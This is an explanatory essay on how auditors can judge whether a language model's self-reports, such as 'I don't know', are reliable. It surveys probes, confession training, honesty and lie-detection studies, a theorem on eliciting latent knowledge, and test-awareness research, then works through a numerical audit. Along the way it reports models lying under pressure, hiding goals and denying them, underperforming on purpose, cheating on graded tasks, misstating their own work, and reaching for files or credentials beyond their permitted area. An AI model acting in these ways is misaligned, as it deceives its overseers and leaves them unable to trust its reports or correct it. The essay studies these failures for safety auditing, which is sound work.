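Chalmers points out that to build a probe for knowledge, researchers need to know the truth about the training examples. This is easy for the board game Othello, where they can see which squares are occupied, but much harder in realistic settings. Researchers can strengthen the probe's evidence by changing the model's activations. When they altered the pattern that marked a black piece so that it marked a white one, the model chose moves that suited the altered board.

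Even with correct labels, a probe may learn something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) suggest that a probe meant to detect truth might respond to what experts widely believe. Truth and expert belief would match on most training sentences but differ where experts are wrong, such as on a composer's birth year that every reference book gets wrong. An early probe for truth also failed when other researchers tested it on negated sentences.

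Friedman and Duede add that a model might accept a claim without believing it. People do this when they treat something as settled for a practical purpose, and they may stop when the stakes change. Researchers would have to observe how the model behaves across many situations to tell acceptance from belief, and a probe trained on a list of sentences does not capture that behavior.

### Where the circle returns

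Each of these keys can become circular if the model helps to make it. Suppose an auditor trains a probe to predict when the model in the earlier example will say "I know". That model knows 80 of 100 well-known composers' birth years, and its reports have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It claims to know 72 of the years it knows and 6 it doesn't, and it denies knowing 8 it does. A probe that predicted these reports perfectly would be wrong about whether the model knows 14 of the years. An auditor who used the probe as the key would mark all 100 reports correct.

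The circularity can be harder to notice when the model labels something other than its answers. Anthropic researchers used a tool to break Claude's activations into millions of features, then had Claude help interpret them. Chalmers calls this "somewhat questionable". If Claude misunderstands a concept, it may misdescribe the feature for that concept in the same way.

Labels from a different model avoid the circularity of checking a model's reports against themselves, but they have a similar weakness. Dietz and colleagues compared their method with probes trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts about other models' responses. The best probe for Qwen3-14B matched 88.2 percent of the verdicts. This figure measures agreement with Claude's verdicts, which may not reflect what was going on inside Qwen.

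A test of honesty can become circular if it treats the model's answer in a neutral setting as its real belief. In such a test, the auditor asks a question plainly, asks it again while giving the model a reason to lie, and counts a changed answer as dishonest. Dietz and colleagues used a similar comparison to produce training examples, giving a model the same task under neutral and biased instructions. A difference between the responses shows that the instructions affected the answer, but Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that "we do not know what the model was actually thinking".

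Qwen3, a censored model, gives false answers about Tiananmen Square even in response to a plain question that puts no pressure on it to lie. An auditor who took those answers as the model's beliefs would conclude that it was honest if it repeated them under pressure. She would need facts from another source to discover the mistake.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tries to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflects how often its repeated answers to the same question agree. This training could make the model's reports more informative, because inconsistent answers are often wrong. But it would also teach the model to report high confidence in any mistake it makes consistently.

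A model's judgement of its own output can still be useful if someone tests that judgement independently. Casademunt and colleagues could show that censored models were good at recognising their own falsehoods because the researchers had more than 1,500 facts that did not come from those models.

### How much each key asks of a doubter

The table lists the answer keys by how much they require from a doubter, starting with the least. This order is for a doubter who suspects that the model is hiding what it knows. If he only wants to check whether the model knows what it claims to know, looking up the answers could come first.

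| Key | What the doubter has to grant | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Planted knowledge | The training records are accurate and the training worked | Whether the result applies to facts learned in the ordinary way |
| Public answers | The reference is right and, when an answer is wrong, the model was trying | Whether a wrong answer means ignorance or withholding |
| Censored models | The reference facts are right, and the methods used to bring them out did not supply them | Whether the model lacks the facts that never appear |
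| Output probabilities | The probabilities are accurate for questions of this kind, and training has not lowered the probability of a concealed answer | Whether a report that disagrees is wrong or uses additional information |
| Probes | The labels are right and independent of the reports, and the probe detects knowledge itself, including on new questions | Whether the probe has found what the model believes or something that usually goes with it |

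## Whether reliability carries over to questions nobody can check

An auditor mainly needs a model's reports on questions she has no answer key for, such as whether a program contains a flaw that no engineer has spotted, or whether the model has told her everything it knows. To rely on those reports, she has to infer their reliability from how reliable the model's reports were on questions she could check.

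### The carry-over inference

Her reasoning has two premises and a conclusion.

- **The record.** On questions the auditor can check, the model's reports have a certain accuracy, *a*.
- **The same process.** Whatever produces those reports also produces the reports on questions she cannot check, and works equally well there.
- **The conclusion.** On questions she cannot check, the reports also have an accuracy of about *a*.

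She can make the record more precise by asking more questions. That does little to support the same-process premise, because every question she adds is one she can check. Suppose she gives the premise a probability of *p* and expects an accuracy of *b* if it is false. Then, on the unchecked questions:

- Expected accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

If *a* is 0.95, *b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.8, she should expect an accuracy of 0.86. A perfect record would raise this to only 0.90, while raising *p* to 0.95 with the old record would raise it to 0.93.

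"Accuracy" here must mean sensitivity and specificity, not the share of reports that are right. In the composer example, the reporting process was the same throughout, but "I know" was right far less often where the model knew fewer of the birth years. So even if sensitivity and specificity carry over to an unchecked subject, the auditor still needs some idea of how much the model knows about it.

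### Training on questions with known answers

Developers could try to make the same-process premise true by training. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, by Ethan Perez and Robert Long, is about consciousness and desire, where nobody can check a model's answers. It proposes training a model on many questions about itself that researchers can answer, such as questions about its capabilities, and then testing it on categories of question left out of the training. If the model does well on those too, Perez and Long think it plausible that it is consulting its own states, and that this ability would extend to questions about pain or desire.

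Perez and Long also recommend that developers avoid rewarding particular answers about the model's inner life and control for what it could have learned from text about models. They suggest that researchers then check whether the model's answers are consistent, whether variants of the model give similar answers, whether the answers hold up when the model is given contrary evidence, and whether a plausible internal state helps to cause them. They are not confident that these safeguards will be enough, and they warn that the training could alter the states being studied.

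Consistency and agreement are the weakest of these checks, since the models in *Strangers to Themselves* had both and still showed little self-knowledge. Success on the left-out categories is better evidence, because a model whose accuracy has carried over to many new kinds of question is more likely to stay accurate on the next kind. But researchers can observe this only on questions with known answers, and the results so far are mixed. Kadavath and colleagues' training on trivia carried over only partly to arithmetic and programming.

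An instrument can also work well up to a limit and then fail. A mercury thermometer that is accurate in a kitchen is useless in a furnace, because mercury boils at about 357 °C. People can predict this failure because they know how the thermometer works. Nobody yet understands a language model's self-reports well enough to say where they would stop being reliable.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to give one kind of self-report. After answering a user, a version of GPT-5 Thinking was prompted to write a confession that listed the instructions its answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and mentioned anything it was unsure about. A separate model scored the confession for honesty alone. This score did not affect the reward for the original answer, so admitting to a broken rule did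 not lower that reward.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from those used in training. On average, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of breaches it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9 percent if it broke them in half of all cases, and 44 percent if it broke them in a tenth. OpenAI says almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, for instance over ambiguous instructions.

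In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote an incorrect word count after each sentence, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

A further experiment used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to grade both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, which seemed to improve while a stronger evaluator found they were getting worse. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a coherent story that satisfies a judge.

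That explanation gives some support to the same-process premise, since if honesty is easiest for a model when a judge is evaluating it, honesty may also be easiest elsewhere. The explanation is less convincing when the judge has no evidence to compare with the confession, because a false "I have told you everything" needs no elaborate story and is as easy to write as a true one.

### Anthropic's honesty study

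Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested carry-over more directly. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They built five settings in which Claude models lied, and ruled out training examples or labels that required understanding those settings, though they could use material on unrelated subjects. Their methods therefore faced the same limits as an auditor without an answer key, but the researchers had a key for scoring the results.

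| Setting | What the model does | Why it probably knows better | Honesty reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a role | Misstates a fact while playing, for instance, a campaign worker | It states the fact correctly without the pressure | Near or above 80% |
| Harmful request | Picks a wrong answer when the user hints at misuse | It picks the right one when the question is neutral | Near or above 80% |
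| Secret instruction | Follows an encrypted instruction and denies having one | It could not follow the instruction without reading it | Near or above 80% |
| Missing password | Gets mathematics problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them with the password | 58% of the unlocked model's performance |
| Hidden goal | Exploits quirks of the programs that score models in training, and denies it | It gives the goal away under some unusual prompts | 36% after honesty training, 10% with prompting alone |

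The best training examples showed a model confessing to other deceptions. In one, a car-repair assistant instructed to play down dangerous faults tells a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the assistant admits it was not. Training on such examples raised average honesty across the five settings from 27 to 52 percent, and also prompting the models to be honest raised it to 65 percent. Training on ordinary code or web text had clearly less effect, so the improvement did not come simply from the models forgetting how to lie.

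Wang and colleagues also asked each model to judge whether quoted transcripts of its own answers contained falsehoods, without telling it that it had written them. This simple method had an average AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 when honesty training and prompting were combined. More complicated methods did worse. Adding an honesty pattern to the activations gave 0.54, barely above chance, and the researchers abandoned truth probes after poor early results.

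Having a model mark its own answers resembles the quiz at the start, but here the researchers compared its verdicts with an answer key. In four of the five settings, a Claude model made the key using facts the researchers supplied about the setting, such as the decoded secret instruction. The score of 0.82 is therefore evidence about these models, although Wang and colleagues were not always certain their labels were right.

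Wang and colleagues had trained three of the models to lie, but not to defend the lies when asked about them in another context. A model that kept its story consistent everywhere would presumably mark its own lies as true, and so pass the test whether or not it was honest. They made little effort to build such a model.

Examples about car repair made models more honest about secret instructions, which supports the same-process premise. The support is weakest for questions about a model's hidden goal, where models remained least honest. An auditor would most want support there, because those questions are the closest to asking a model what it is keeping back. The researchers are also unsure how well the model knows its hidden goal, so some of its denials may be mistakes.

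Wang and colleagues point out that an auditor who can verify confessions might not need to give the model any special training. They asked the model with the hidden goal the same question four times, using a prompt for honesty. At least one of the four answers was honest about as often as a single answer was after their best intervention. This helps when a confession contains something the auditor can follow up, but if she can't verify any of the four answers, she can't pick out the honest one.

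### Was there any dishonesty to remove?

Sam Marks, who co-wrote Anthropic's study, has argued that honesty training generalises only if it includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. For example, a model trained to say that elephants are larger than mice would have said so anyway, so the training gives it no practice in choosing truth over falsehood and should not make it more honest elsewhere.

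Marks applies this to OpenAI's experiment, where nothing in the ordinary training tasks specifically encouraged false confessions and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before confession training. Its confessions may therefore have improved by becoming more thorough rather than more honest. OpenAI researchers replied that they had also examined the model's errors from before this training and found no deliberate omissions. This counters the worry that the original model was hiding things, but it also supports Marks's point that there was little dishonesty to correct.

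They also cited the experiment with the weak judge, where the model learned to deceive in its answers without anyone intending to teach it to. This is a better test, though the confessions given without confession training may have been careless instead of dishonest. Marks would like researchers to repeat the work in a setting where a model without that training gives false confessions. Without such a setting, a high rate of confession shows mainly that a model reports accurately when it has no reason not to.

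### The weather reporter

The most general argument against reliability carrying over is about training. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically and prove that a large class of training methods cannot be guaranteed to solve it.

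An example is a model that answers questions about the weather. The model and its developers see the same reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can reward the model for stating the temperature correctly, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot reward it for being right about whether the sun was shining. The model may be able to work this out from the other measurements, perhaps better than the developers can, and they want it to give its own best guess.

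The paper separates truth from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. Let *Y* be the fact in question. Two models could then follow these rules:

- **Honest model:** give the value *y* with the highest *P*(*Y* = *y*), according to the model's beliefs and everything it observes
- **Evaluation simulator:** give the value *y* with the highest *P*(*Y* = *y*), given only what the evaluator observes

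The evaluation simulator gives the answer the evaluator would judge to be true. If the evaluator is right about every training question, and the honest model is capable enough to be right too, the simulator and the honest model give the same answers and receive the same rewards.

Friedl and colleagues show how an honest model and an evaluation simulator can give different answers, using the example of a model that labels computer code as correct or faulty. An engineer marks the labels and makes no mistakes during training. Afterwards, the model sees code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest model calls the code faulty, but the evaluation simulator calls it correct, as the engineer would. The weather reporter could fail in the same way. On a warm, dry day, its developers might assume that the sun was shining. A model that had inferred from the measurements that it was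 cloudy would tell them so only if it were honest.

A similar problem arises with the composer. Suppose one model says "That is everything I have on him" when it has nothing left to tell, and another says it when the auditor's reference book has nothing more. The two behave alike unless they have a fact that is missing from the book, and then the auditor can't check the answer. This goes slightly beyond the paper, whose questions are about the world and not about the model, but the evaluator faces a similar limit in both cases.

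### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem says that training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model if four conditions hold.

- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
- The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training.
- The training method has no preference among models that perform optimally in every training situation.

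Both models perform optimally in training, so a training method that does not favor one over the other may produce either. An auditor who tests the finished model on questions the evaluator can mark cannot tell which one she has. If she starts out thinking the two equally likely, she should still think so after 10,000 correct answers, because both models would have given all of them.

Training is more harmful if the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer passes 10 faulty programs out of 1,000 because they all contain a type of fault he doesn't know about. A model that labels every program correctly earns 990 points, and one that predicts his verdicts earns 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every model that performs optimally in such training is an evaluation simulator. But if the engineer's mistakes are random,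 a model can't learn to copy them, and honesty may still earn the most points.

The paper also makes simplifying assumptions, most of which make honesty easier to achieve. It assumes that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, that every question has one clear meaning, that the model is never wrong about what it observes, and that the evaluator reasons correctly from what it sees. It also treats each answer as a single best guess, so the theorem does not cover reports such as "I'm 70 percent sure".

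The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't give the probability that training will go wrong. It partly restates a familiar limit on learning from experience, since no record of past readings guarantees that a fuel gauge will work tomorrow. But few people have a specific reason to expect the gauge to fail, whereas here a specific rival explanation would fit the model's record equally well. That explanation is plausible because a model trained on human writing has learned a great deal about what people believe. For the ambitious position, this means that good behaviour in training and testing cannot by itself convince a doubter. An auditor with the modest aim can continue if she has some reason to think the rival explanation is unlikely for her questions.

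### What the theorem leaves possible

Real training methods might favour whichever way of answering is easier for a network to learn, but nobody knows whether that is honesty or simulating what an overseer would believe. The secret-instruction setting in Anthropic's study offers a little evidence for honesty. A model that simulated an uninformed overseer's beliefs should have kept denying its secret instructions, but after honesty training on other subjects, the model revealed most of them. This evidence is limited because an overseer could easily have decoded the cipher, which only shifted each letter by 19 places.

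Developers can also use evidence from inside the model, during training or afterwards. The theorem covers only methods that rely on behaviour, and two models that give the same answers may compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. The mechanism studies described earlier could help if they showed that the same components produce reports on both checked and unchecked questions. An auditor can also plant knowledge that the evaluator lacks and see whether the model reveals it.

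Some questions that nobody can check now will have answers later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the position they had calculated. An auditor could record a model's reports on open questions and score them when the answers become known. This would test whether reliability carries over to questions that nobody could check at the time, though the questions that get settled may be easier than the rest.

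### Training on the check

Developers may be tempted to use a good check in training as well. Suppose a probe flags 90 of every 100 false denials, and they penalise the model whenever it does. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer making false denials or by making them all resemble the 10 that the probe missed. Either way, the probe will eventually flag nothing. A clean result after training is therefore no longer evidence of honesty, because it would appear whether or not the model was honest.

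Wang and colleagues raise this problem for their own methods. A developer might want to reward a model based on what a more honest version of it says about its answers. That would require a lie detector that still works after the model has been trained against it, and they did not test whether theirs would.

OpenAI's design removes one incentive for dishonest confessions, since a confession never lowers the reward for the original answer. But a judge still scores the confession, so the judge's approval is not independent evidence of its honesty. In the experiment with the weak judge, OpenAI needed a stronger evaluator to discover that the answers were getting worse.

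An auditor therefore needs at least one check that developers have kept out of training. Leaving it out of the reward may not be enough. If developers train 20 versions of a model and release the one that does best on the check, they have selected for passing it, and the score will tend to overstate how reliable the model is.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an untouched check may mislead if the model reports differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Let *w* be the share of test cases in which it believes this, and *v* the share in ordinary use. Suppose its reports have accuracy *t* when it believes it is in a test and *u* when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then:

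- Accuracy in the test − accuracy in use = (*w* − *v*)(*t* − *u*)

A model might recognise 70 percent of test questions as tests and mistake 10 percent of ordinary questions for tests. If its reports are 95 percent accurate when it thinks it is being tested and 75 percent accurate otherwise, the test will show an accuracy of 89 percent, but users will get 77 percent. The gap disappears if the model reports the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or if it cannot tell tests from ordinary use.

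Recent models can often tell when they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a safety test with the same models in real use at OpenAI. The test measured whether a model respected warnings it came across during a long task. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

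Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, probably because they misjudged its purpose. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

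The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, the result means that an auditor can't assume that tests make a model look better than it is and lower its score to compensate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. Tests may therefore remain useful for comparing two models even if they give the wrong rate for both.

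Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. It also reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials outside its permitted area in 3.1 percent of more than 1,800 test scenarios, down from 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. Some of that improvement could come from the model recognising the scenarios as tests.

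The system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on testing the model, includes evidence from the model's internals. An investigating model with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and another model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such an influence in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic has measured something close to *w* in the formula above, but an auditor also needs *t* − *u*.

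A small outside experiment points to a large effect in one case. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding a line to the prompt that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. This need not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing a test had no significant effect, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, and that kind of information did change behaviour in their experiment.

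peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. But it also turned up a false self-report of the sort that worries auditors. In other tasks, Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered to what the code did. At first the model had seemed so honest that the graders looked faulty for marking it as cheating.

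### How much recognition matters

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1 percent, and a 2026 study which found that models' stated recognition of a test had limited effects on their behaviour. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The effect seems to vary greatly with the model and the task, so an auditor can't use an estimate from another model.

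Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not show how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in the activations of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows only that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two. Probes may also pick up the style of test questions, which is one reason *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, recommends that researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

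Intervening on a model's activations gives better evidence that information about being tested affects its behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card about suppressing a pattern in a Claude model's activations that distinguished tests from conversations. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, and the model mentioned tests less often. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects, so the original pattern had been making the model behave somewhat better. An auditor with access to the activations could suppress the same pattern while asking the model what it knows, and see whether "I don't know" changes to an answer.

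According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It adds that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release. A model that recognised tests and did this would falsely answer "I don't know" mainly in the tests meant to establish what it knows.

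Training may give a model separate habits for graded and ungraded work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment of August 2026 that trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model went on to cheat on other graded tasks. In other situations it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, unless researchers made them look graded. If self-reports split the same way, the same-process premise would be false. An audit that looked like an exam would then measure a different habit from the one users depend on.

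This problem affects some reports less than others. Users often ask when a composer was born, so an auditor who mixes such questions into ordinary conversations gives the model few clues that it is being tested. The question "Are you withholding anything?" is much more likely to come from a tester. Realistic test settings also get harder to build, because a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, as OpenAI notes.

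An evaluator could avoid staging a test by grading reports that models have already given to real users. This evidence is less likely to be distorted by a model detecting that it is being tested but, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot get it because the conversations are private. Developers who can get it would be auditing their own models.

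## An audit worked through with numbers

An auction house is selling a composer's manuscript. The seller has set a reserve price, the lowest bid she will accept, and bidders must not learn it. The house wants a language model to answer bidders' questions, but it trained the model on house files that may have included the reserve price. When an auditor asks, the model replies that it doesn't know the price. The auditor has to decide how far to trust this denial.

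The auction house is an invented example and its audit results are illustrative, though most of the steps have counterparts in published audits.

### Fixing the claim

"I don't know the price" could mean that the model never learned the price, that it can't recall it at the moment, or that it isn't supposed to say. The auditor counts the model as knowing a price if it can use it, for instance to pick the only acceptable bid from a list. She will test whether the model really can't use a price when it tells a member of staff who asks that it doesn't know.

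She also fixes the wording of her question. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models played a trader who had acted on a confidential tip about a merger. The researchers then asked whether non-public information had reached the trader before the announcement. When the question was framed positively, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 59 percentage points higher if the manager reading the answer did not already know about it, and Qwen's was 25 points higher. When the question was framed negatively, the differences were 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen. The auditor therefore never changes the wording or hints that she already knows the answer.

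Finally, she needs a starting probability that the model lacks the reserve price. The manuscript's file had two versions, only one of which gave the price, and nobody recorded which one the house used to train the model. She assumes that the model would have learned the price from the fuller version, so she starts at 50 percent.

### Planting the prices

The auditor's colleagues write files for 200 invented manuscripts, put a reserve price in 100 of the files, chosen at random, and train a copy of the model on all 200. They then check that the copy can use the 100 prices.

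In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made a similar check on models they had trained to know a user's gender but deny knowing it. On questions that depended on the user's gender, these models did about as well as an ordinary model with the gender in its prompt. Without it, the ordinary model performed at or near chance. If the auction house's model can't use one of its planted prices, the auditor's colleagues replace that manuscript with another.

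This check has a drawback that *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes as a form of circularity. Showing that a model secretly believes something is a kind of lie detection, so a test can include only secrets that researchers can already detect in some setting. The auditor may therefore find fewer false denials than she would for better-hidden knowledge.

An auditor who used real restricted facts wouldn't have to plant any, but the answer key might be unreliable. Cooney and colleagues checked WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and estimated that roughly a third of the questions may be mislabelled.

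The person who questions the model should not know which files contained prices. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether investigators could identify models that deliberately underperform, kept the investigators separate from the team that built the models. It began with a trial on three ordinary models and two underperforming ones, partly to look for gaps in this separation. The auditor could run a similar trial with a few extra manuscripts.

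### Deciding what would count against the model

Before seeing any answers, the auditor writes down that she will not rely on the model's denials if it denies knowing more than 12 of the 100 planted prices. With 13 false denials, the true rate could plausibly be above 20 percent, which she considers too high.

She also puts the questions to an outside model, a copy that never saw the 200 files. It can't know which manuscripts have planted prices, so its denials of knowledge should be split about evenly between the two halves. If the two halves differ by more than 10 denials, she will discard the results, because something in the questions may be giving the answer away.

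| | 100 prices planted | 100 prices not planted |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model denies knowing | 10 | 85 |
| Audited model claims to know | 90 | 15 |
| Outside model denies knowing | 84 | 86 |

The model passes both tests, but it also reports knowing 15 prices that nobody gave it, which is a realistic mistake. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, it falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5 percent.

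### Computing what a denial is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one possibility over another. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, an introduction for eye doctors, define it as the probability of a test result in someone with a disease divided by the probability of the same result in someone without it. Here the result is a denial, and the auditor wants to know how strongly it suggests that the model lacks the price:

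- Likelihood ratio = *P*(denial, if the price is absent) / *P*(denial, if the price is present) = 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5

To use the ratio, she converts her starting probability to odds by dividing it by 1 minus itself. A probability of 50 percent gives odds of 1. She multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back:

- New odds = 1 × 8.5 = 8.5
- New probability = 8.5 / (8.5 + 1) ≈ 0.89

The denial therefore raises the probability that the model lacks the price from 50 to about 89 percent. Counting gives the same answer, because 85 of the 95 denials in the test were true. Parikh and colleagues give a rough scale for medical tests, in which ratios from 5 to 10 produce a moderate change and ratios above 10 produce a large one.

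The 10 percent rate of false denials comes from only 100 cases, so the auditor calculates a 95 percent interval for it. She uses Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96:

- Interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 5.5 to 17.4 percent. If the model denies 85 percent of absent prices, the likelihood ratio could range from about 4.9 to 15.4, and the final probability from 83 to 94 percent. The true range is a little wider, because the 85 percent is also an estimate.

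This calculation treats the 100 cases as independent. If the auditor had asked about ten prices ten times each, she would also have had 100 answers, but the model might have treated each price the same way every time. She would then have had only ten independent cases, and one false denial in ten gives an interval of about 2 to 40 percent. One of the audits by Cooney and colleagues asked models 78 questions about a single secret, the user's gender, and 80 control questions about matters such as age and hair colour. A set like that shows how consistently a model denies one secret, but not how many different secrets it would deny.

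### When the model has a reason to hide the price

Suppose the house has also trained the model to protect sellers, and the model now denies knowing 40 of the 100 planted prices. Everything else stays the same. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.85 / 0.40 = 2.125, so a denial raises the probability from 50 percent to only 68 percent.

An increase of this size is plausible. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents, after checking that each knew what the customer was owed. DeepSeek V4 Pro made false claims in about 2 percent of cases when it had no reason to mislead the customer. When its instructions gave it a business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie, the rate rose to 52 to 54 percent. GPT-5.5 made no false claims in either condition. The lies were about refunds and similar entitlements,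 not the models' own knowledge, but they show that an auditor can't assume a rate measured without a motive to mislead will hold when the model has one.

Doctors have a similar problem. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* warns that likelihood ratios vary with the setting, earlier tests and the kind of patient. The auditor should therefore repeat the planted test with the motive in place, for instance by asking as a bidder. Researchers can also train models to resist questioning. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses AuditBench for testing, a collection of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to confess to it. Explaining the test to the model is unlikely to help. When *Strangers to Themselves* described its full measurement procedure to models, their self-reports became no more informative, and they denied misbehaviour more strongly.

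If the model always denied knowing the prices it knew, the ratio would be 0.85 / 1, and a denial would lower the probability that it didn't know a price from 50 to 46 percent. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that GPT-4.1 did this with hidden goals. They questioned it after tasks in which its instructions either did or did not include a secret objective, with 20 transcripts of each kind per task. It never admitted to having one, so its denials were no evidence that it had none.

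They then trained it on 770 short examples of answering a factual question and then truthfully saying whether the answer was right. Afterward, it admitted to nearly all the secret objectives and falsely confessed in at most 1 percent of cases. Their average scores imply that it still denied about 3 or 4 percent of the objectives, which would give its denials a likelihood ratio of roughly 25 to 33. But those objectives were in the model's instructions, so the result may not apply to knowledge from training.

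### Asking the model to confirm its denial

An easier audit would skip the planted prices and ask the model whether it is sure. A model that always says yes would pass whether or not it has the price. The probability of a "yes" is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the starting probability does not change.

Parikh and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several sensible starting probabilities. The table does this for the three audits.

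| Chance that the price is absent, before the audit | After a denial, with 10% false denials | After a denial, with 40% false denials | After the model only confirms its denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 35% | 20% |
| 50% | 89% | 68% | 50% |
| 80% | 97% | 89% | 80% |

The auditor could easily give a confirmation too much weight. Doctors combine test results by multiplying their likelihood ratios, which works only if the tests make independent errors. If the auditor counted the denial and its confirmation as two results with a ratio of 8.5 each, she would get 72.25 and be almost 99 percent sure, when she should still be only 89 percent sure.

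The auditor could get further evidence from a probe developed by Cooney and colleagues, which reads a model's activations as it answers a question about whether it lied. On models they had trained to conceal something, the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, was 0.65. Suppose it did equally well on both and its errors were unrelated to the model's denials. If it then passed a denial from the model with a motive to hide, the ratio of 2.125 would be multiplied by 0.65 / 0.35, and the probability would rise from 68 to about 80 percent. The probe scored 0.81 on models that were only following instructions to lie, so the auditor would first have to measure its accuracy on her own planted cases.

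### Wording the verdict

An auditor with the modest aim could write:

When staff ask this model for a reserve price and it denies knowing the price, the probability that it does not have it rises from 50 percent to about 89 percent (83 to 94, allowing for sampling error in the rate of false denials). This assumes that the model treats the manuscript on sale like the invented ones and has no reason to hide prices from staff. The audit did not cover the model's answers to bidders.

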